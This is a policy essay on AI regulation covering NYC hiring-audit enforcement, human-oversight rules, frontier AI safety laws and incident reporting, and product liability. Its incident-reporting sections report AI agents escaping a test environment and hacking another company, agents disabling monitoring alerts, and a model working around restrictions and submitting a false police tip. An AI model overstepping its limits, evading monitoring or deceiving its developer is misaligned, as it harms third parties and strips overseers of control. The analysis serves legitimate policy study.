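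The 1% chance of a fine was probably too high an estimate. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tried to complain through the city's 311 hotline, but DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

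City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. One company could account for more than one of the 17 potential violations, and the city declined to investigate all of them.

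The choice of companies is a bigger problem than the missed violations. All 32 came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published an audit, so the review couldn't find an employer that had hidden its audit. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this means little because it had examined only employers that had at least tried to comply.

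*Null Compliance* attributes some of this to the law, which it says gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did. The department's reply supports the staff's conclusion, since it said it relied on complaints because it lacked resources. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

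That reply came from the previous city administration. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect tougher enforcement from a department with more money and staff, and advises them to inventory their hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

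The duties have not changed. A bill that council member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaints portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not issue fines. The bill is still in committee, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees and places no new duty on private employers.

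### Weak theory or weak enforcement

Weak enforcement explains much of the lack of published audits. Employers had little to fear from a department that waited for complaints and received two. Better enforcement could also resolve many cases of null compliance. A student can't find out why a company has published nothing, but the commissioner can ask and, as WilmerHale notes, has subpoena power. So the assumption that employers will audit their tools and publish the results has not been fairly tested.

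The assumption about applicants did worse, because it failed even where employers complied. The students looked through 17 to 19 pages per search on average and often found nothing. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. The 18 reports included 13 distinct ones, since some employers had posted their vendor's report, and none of the 13 explained enough for an applicant to make a decision. Applicants also don't learn how biased the employer's human reviewers are, so someone who chooses human review because of a ratio of 0.75 might do worse. These problems would remain even if the city fined every employer that posted nothing, which makes this a theory failure.

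The researchers think a standard format and a central register would make audits easier to find and compare. That would help journalists and lawyers more than applicants, because I suspect most people who need a job would apply anyway.

Stricter enforcement would also give employers more reason to avoid the law's definition of a covered tool. If fines were certain, an employer with a bad audit result could legally escape the law by giving the tool's score less weight. The researchers would therefore apply the law to any tool that produces a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the tool. Illinois has gone further. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions as well as requiring notices, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). That prohibition doesn't depend on applicants reading the notices, though someone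 still has to detect the discrimination.

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The worst audit results may be missing, and no register tracks the others from year to year. The researchers think the law's most likely benefit is that employers have had to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That reduces algorithmic bias by definition, but it reduces discrimination only if the people who now make the decisions are fairer than the software.

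### Rules that put a person in charge

European law relies more on a person inside the organisation making the decision than on applicants. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but under the first two, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 if lenders draw strongly on it.

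Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including hiring software, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The EU has postponed these duties for hiring tools until December 2027.

Both articles assume that a person who looks at the machine's output will catch its mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues that people can't do the job these policies give them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. The requirement then does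 harm, because it reassures the public about tools that nobody should have adopted, and shifts the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the clerk who approved the decision. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, Green would make it justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

### Experiments on automation bias

Recent experiments support Green's view of reviewers' abilities. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from simulated AI models. People who worked without AI, or with an unbiased model, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. People whose model favoured one race favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, their choices were biased even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

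The participants in that study were not making real hires, but professionals seem to do little better. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair.

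Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

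A reviewer can also do damage by overruling a machine that is right. Take yes-or-no decisions, and suppose the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer overrules a share *c* of the wrong decisions and a share *w* of the right ones. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who overrules 40% of its errors and 5% of its correct decisions leaves an error rate of 10.5%, slightly worse than no review. If the tool is wrong 30% of the time, the same reviewer cuts the error rate to 21.5%. Review is therefore most useful for bad tools, and as tools improve, reviewers must be more selective about which decisions they overrule to be of any use.

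Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

### When review helps

Defenders of human review can object that reviewers in laboratory studies usually see only the information the software uses, while reviewers on the job often know more. The best evidence for this comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the software to show some staff wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They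 had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see that a score didn't fit without knowing about the fault.

Another defence of human review is that it does more than catch errors. Article 22 lets a person explain their circumstances to someone with the power to change the decision. An applicant might say that the software misread a career break as unemployment, which gives the reviewer information the software never had. This is a good argument for review on request, but a much weaker one for routine approval of every decision, where the reviewer doesn't hear from the people affected.

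Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did, but people liked them less, so an employer that wants fast, satisfied reviewers has a reason to avoid them. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, so awareness of bias, which Article 14 emphasises, seems to help a little.

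Organisations can also assign human reviewers to the cases where review is most useful. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk so that two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. Results published in 2025 showed that this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual two readers without AI, with 44% less reading work. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it doesn't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught.

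Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum for how many of the software's errors reviewers must correct. An employer could cheaply measure how many they do correct by slipping old applications that the software is known to have misjudged into their queue.

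## Published safety frameworks and incident reports

New York City at least tells employers what to measure, but legislators have mostly let the developers of the most capable AI models decide what safety requires. Laws in California, New York and Illinois make these companies publish their own rules for preventing catastrophes, called a "frontier AI framework", and penalise them for breaking those rules. The companies must also report the worst incidents to the state. The EU asks for something similar through a code of practice under the AI Act.

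### The duties as of December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a company's safety framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does then, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The company must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.

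The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, copies most of this. One large difference, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is that a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law and can write rules to implement it. On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed the first state law to require outside audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

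All three laws apply above the same compute threshold and require safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California and New York, smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but only the large developers can be fined for violations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding, and the European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. Signatories send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps reduce the risk.

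| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Yearly compliance audit by outsiders | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

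In all three states, the deadline drops to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state laws may not last, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules. DWT regards New York's and California's laws as prime targets.

Legislators assume, roughly, that companies will make commitments specific enough to break, and that regulators, journalists and employees can find out whether they keep them. They also assume that fines or bad publicity will make breaking a commitment worse for a company than keeping it, so companies will keep their commitments and catastrophes will become less likely. Incident reporting rests on separate assumptions, that the company will notice the incident, recognise that it counts, and tell a state agency that can do something about it.

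California's fines are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company about 15 times as much, and its maximum rises with revenue.

### A trial without penalties

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far outsiders could confirm that the companies kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion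 with their colleagues.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places.

Outsiders could confirm the least about security. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies scored at most two out of three. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-made audio and images, is misleading because companies that make neither got full marks.

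A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Some had good reasons not to, since describing their defences can help thieves. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether companies kept their word, and no evidence of whether the commitments changed what they did. But they show that outside checking, the second link of the chain, fails when companies don't have to show how they are meeting their promises.

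The study also found that vague promises are hard to score. Companies had committed to "protecting children", and Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" each topic but sets no standard for the approach. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which will matter only if the new office rejects frameworks that lack this detail.

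Illinois goes further by requiring audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor will see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the company, and can't be paid according to the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor and can forbid note-taking. Few firms have both audit experience and expertise in AI safety. The auditor also checks the company against the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework will have an easy audit. A draft of California's SB 53 analysed by the State Assembly would have required audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require them.

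### Whether companies will promise less

Critics can instead predict that the same laws will make companies' promises vaguer, because every specific promise becomes a liability if the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Having to justify changes makes this more embarrassing for the company but doesn't prevent it.

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned vague wording in a company's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that the company denied breaking the law. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Whichever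 reading is right, the ambiguity helped OpenAI, and a company that notices this has little reason to make its framework clearer. But without a published framework, the watchdog would have had nothing to compare the release with.

Anthropic dealt with the same problem by separating its documents. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a compliance framework for the law and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond legal requirements. In February 2026 it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. This only partly fits the critics' prediction. Anthropic explained that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, which would have been a reason to drop the promise even without the law. The new policy is vaguer about when the company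 would stop but more specific about what it would disclose, and it commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports.

Competition had already loosened safety frameworks before these laws passed. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since 2024. These "marginal-risk" clauses assume that when a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, one more model with it adds little risk.

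The reasoning is sound if the rival's model is as dangerous and as easy to get. But the company that benefits from relaxing its safeguards also judges the rival's safeguards, usually with little inside knowledge. If several companies have such a clause, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their safeguards, with each judging that it has added only a little risk. OpenAI's clause does require the company to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

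SB 53 doesn't restrict these clauses. A company that relaxes its safeguards under one is still following its framework, so it hasn't broken a promise. The EU is stricter. Uuk reports that the AI Office told the code's signatories at a July 2026 meeting that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards.

There is some evidence that companies protect themselves with vague wording, but little evidence that the laws weakened their promises. A fair test would count the specific triggers and actions in each framework before and after the laws, and compare the changes at companies the laws cover with those at companies they don't. Even that would give only a rough answer, because there are so few frontier developers.

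### The Hugging Face hack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. This was close to what SB 53's supporters had warned about. Yet California concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

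SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if somebody is killed or hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injured nobody doesn't fit easily into any of these. New York and Illinois adopted the same four categories, so their 72-hour deadline would have made no difference.

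This is a theory failure because OpenAI could follow SB 53 exactly and the state agency that legislators wanted to alert would still hear nothing through it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, and signing SB 53 instead.

Exposure did have consequences, but they came through other laws. In August, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI about the hack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a court to order changes to how the company works and take any profits from its risky practices, which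 could cost it far more than $1 million. He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published technical and independent reports since the hack. The case could lead other companies to keep their promises, or to promise and disclose less.

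The suit mentions an incident that comes closer to SB 53's definition. In early October OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Whether this meets the definition depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI makes that judgment first. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. They faced the same problem with New York City's missing bias audits.

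### Incidents that nobody else noticed

Hugging Face could notice that somebody had broken in, but other incidents are easier to hide. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

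Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. On the published facts, none of this comes close to meeting the definition in SB 53. A reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much either, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident, and a company that monitors its models less closely has less to report.

Suppose a company has had an incident that nobody outside knows about. Disclosing it would cost *D* in lawsuits and lost business. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless the incident comes out anyway, with probability *p*, and then the company pays *D* plus a fine *F* for not reporting. Disclosure is cheaper only if

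*p* > *D* / (*D* + *F*)

If *D* is $10 million and *F* is $1 million, disclosure saves the company money only if the chance of exposure it expects is above 91%. The original RAISE Act allowed a fine of $10 million for a first offence, according to the IAPP, which would have lowered that threshold to 50%. For a company with $10 billion in turnover that faced a 3% fine in the EU, the threshold would be about 3%. If the law doesn't cover the incident, *F* is zero and disclosure never saves money on these terms.

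Companies have other reasons to be open, such as their reputation with staff and customers, and concealment usually makes an incident look worse. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, which makes concealment more likely to be discovered and may matter more than the fine.

### The European inquiries

The EU's code is broader on paper. Its signatories should report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but since August it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, issue fines and order a recall.

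By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

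Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover this conduct because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the companies can answer that they meant to run a closed test and that an escape doesn't turn it into a real-world one. The Commission can respond that developers must notify it while they are still developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the law ignored everything before release. The exemption may also cover only some of the models, since press coverage cited by the attorneys general names GPT-5.6 Sol alongside unreleased ones.

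If the exemption applies, the EU's reporting requirements have a gap at the stage where the incidents of 2026 happened. A company could run its most capable model in a badly isolated test and have to report to the Commission only after releasing the model. SB 53 avoids this gap because its definition of catastrophic risk includes development and the frameworks it requires must cover internal use.

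### The case for disclosure

Supporters of these laws see them as a first step and don't claim that publishing a framework makes a model safe. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma: early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules while the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards. Brookings makes a similar case, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

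The burden also seems light. The leading developers were publishing frameworks before any state required it, and California accepts the safety documents they already release with new models. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a national standard, which it would be unlikely to do if they were a heavy burden.

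A law that requires only what companies already do won't change much at first, but it prevents them from stopping publication when competition gets harder and makes false statements about catastrophic risk illegal. For that purpose, a modest law passed early may be better than a strict one passed after companies have stopped publishing.

The claim about evidence is weaker because of what California collects. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. By the state's own reading, the first summary need not include the Hugging Face hack, so a legislator who relied on it could conclude that 2026 was a quiet year. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, which pilots can report in confidence. California could do the same by requiring reports whenever a model breaks into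 someone else's systems, even if nobody is hurt.

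## Making companies pay for harm

People hurt by an AI product can sue the company behind it, even if no law required the company to report the incident. A successful suit compensates the victim. Legislators who favour liability also count on the threat of a suit to prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to look for the cheapest way to avoid it. The state doesn't have to work out how, which appeals to legislators who doubt that they can write good safety rules for AI.

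### When a precaution pays

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed the standard model of deterrence by liability in the 1980s. A firm takes a precaution when it costs less than it saves in expected damages. If a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of an accident from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the accident would do damage *D*, the firm takes it when

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D*

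A firm that pays for all the harm it causes will take the precautions that are worth their cost to society. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the firm, they sue and win, the firm can pay, and its managers foresaw the damages when they decided on the precaution.

A $30 million precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1% saves society $100 million in expectation, more than three times its cost. But a firm that can lose only $1 billion before it goes bankrupt saves just $10 million, so it declines. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $3 billion to lose. Liability doesn't fully deter such a firm, which is called judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages a court could award.

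A rich firm can also decide against the precaution, for other reasons. If victims recover only 20% of their losses, because some never learn what hurt them and others can't afford a lawyer, the precaution saves the firm $20 million, so the firm doesn't take it. If its managers think the accident is ten times less likely than it is, they expect the precaution to save $10 million, the same as for the firm close to bankruptcy.

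Which AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them a $20 billion liability would bankrupt, because that is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout estimated that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, and that small developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because they might raise the money from investors. These estimates quickly became dated. Trout put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, but Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reported $17 billion for a single quarter. The company still made an operating loss, so revenue is a poor guide to what victims could collect.

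Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to conclude that the industry's main problem isn't companies' inability to pay for the harm they cause. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Both men are racing for a market they think is enormous, and founders tend to be overconfident. Damages that managers regard as remote won't change what they do this year, which is a problem for Shavell's fourth condition.

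Liability also matters less where customers can punish the company themselves. A developer already has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from inventing facts, but much less reason to protect strangers, such as the owner of a website that its AI agents break into.

### What liability did in other industries

Economists have often measured how liability affects research, patents or the size of firms, which is easier than counting the accidents it prevented. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied American manufacturers in the early 1980s in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), using the cost of product liability insurance to measure exposure. Low and moderate liability costs went with more research and more new products. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was negative only when liability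 costs were very high.

This is evidence against the prediction that any liability stifles innovation, though it doesn't show that the new products were safer. It applies best to everyday AI harms such as bad advice. A developer that could be liable for a catastrophe may be in the range where liability reduces innovation. Insurers also quoted the manufacturers a price for their risk, which AI developers often can't get.

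Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a case where liability did harm. Around 1990 the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost it far more than it had earned from the material. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that after the lawsuits, implant patenting fell by about a third relative to patenting for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting didn't change significantly.

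An AI developer that rents out a general model can end up in much the same position as DuPont. If a small customer builds a medical app on the model, harms people and goes out of business, the victims will look for someone else who can pay. The developer may respond by banning medical uses. But DuPont gave up a tiny market, while an AI developer that banned every risky use would lose much of its business, so it has more reason to make the model safer instead.

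Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, examined whether companies escape liability by leaving dangerous work to small firms with few assets. They compared industries with different levels of worker exposure to carcinogens, and estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The figure is uncertain because hazardous industries may have suited small firms for other reasons. The finding applies only partly to AI, because training a leading model costs too much for a shell company. But a start-up with almost no assets can build a risky product on someone else's model.

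### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will make companies that sell defective software in the EU, including AI, liable for the harm it does even if they weren't careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The first published text said 9 December, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

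The directive mostly makes it easier to connect the harm to the company. Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company can try to prove otherwise. Suing also becomes more worthwhile. Contract terms can't exclude liability, and victims no longer have to bear €500 of property damage themselves, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

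The directive does less to make sure that companies can pay. It doesn't require them to be insured, and member states can choose whether to set up schemes to compensate the victims of insolvent companies. Companies also escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. It doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its agent to the customer. As a company, Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive for a hack like the one in July. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product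 on the market or into service, which may protect it if a model escapes from a test.

Some victims may have to wait because each country has to write the directive into its own law. Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a country has passed such a law, a victim generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although courts must read existing law in line with it as far as they can. Any gap in Austria would be an implementation failure and wouldn't show whether the directive deters companies.

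The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have given similar help with evidence to people suing over carelessness, including for harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, and that one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is enough. But the AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, which may deter companies but don't compensate the people they hurt.

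### American bills and lawsuits

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mostly on the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. Two Senate bills from 2025 would change this. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish technical information about them. Since January 2026, companies in California can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

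In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida made it easier to trace harm to an AI company by letting a mother's suit proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, so the family could argue that the design was defective without treating the chatbot as a person who had said something harmful. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

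Causation is also central to the suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases, including one from a father who blames ChatGPT for his 15-year-old son's death. Chat logs give these families better evidence than most victims have, because they record what the product told the user. But the logs don't show what would have happened without those conversations, and OpenAI can point to other causes. Causation may be easier to prove in a suit filed in October by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to come off her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

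The plaintiff in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts widely accept this defense, developers will expect to pay little for violence by their users. If courts reject it, developers will have more reason to look for warning signs, but also to monitor and report harmless people.

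State governments can sue when victims don't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. States can generally sue over misleading claims without proving that the claims caused a particular death. The day before, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. A class action makes it worth suing over losses too small for any one family to pursue.

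Juries may also weaken deterrence by blaming users. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that mock jurors shifted fault from the company that deployed a generative AI system to the person using it. In many American states, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. If a stranger suffers a $10 million loss and the jury puts 40% of the fault on a user with no money, the company pays $6 million and the victim can't recover the rest. The study's proposed remedy is joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from either the company or the user. The EU directive already lets victims do this when several companies are liable, and it doesn't reduce what a company owes because a third party also contributed. The burden would be heaviest for small companies, which might have to pay for mistakes that were mostly a user's.

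### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance could help companies pay for the harm they cause and consider the risk in advance. An insurer can pay damages that would bankrupt its client, and a yearly premium is harder for a confident founder to ignore than an unlikely disaster. To limit its losses, the insurer may charge careful clients less, inspect clients, or refuse to cover risky ones.

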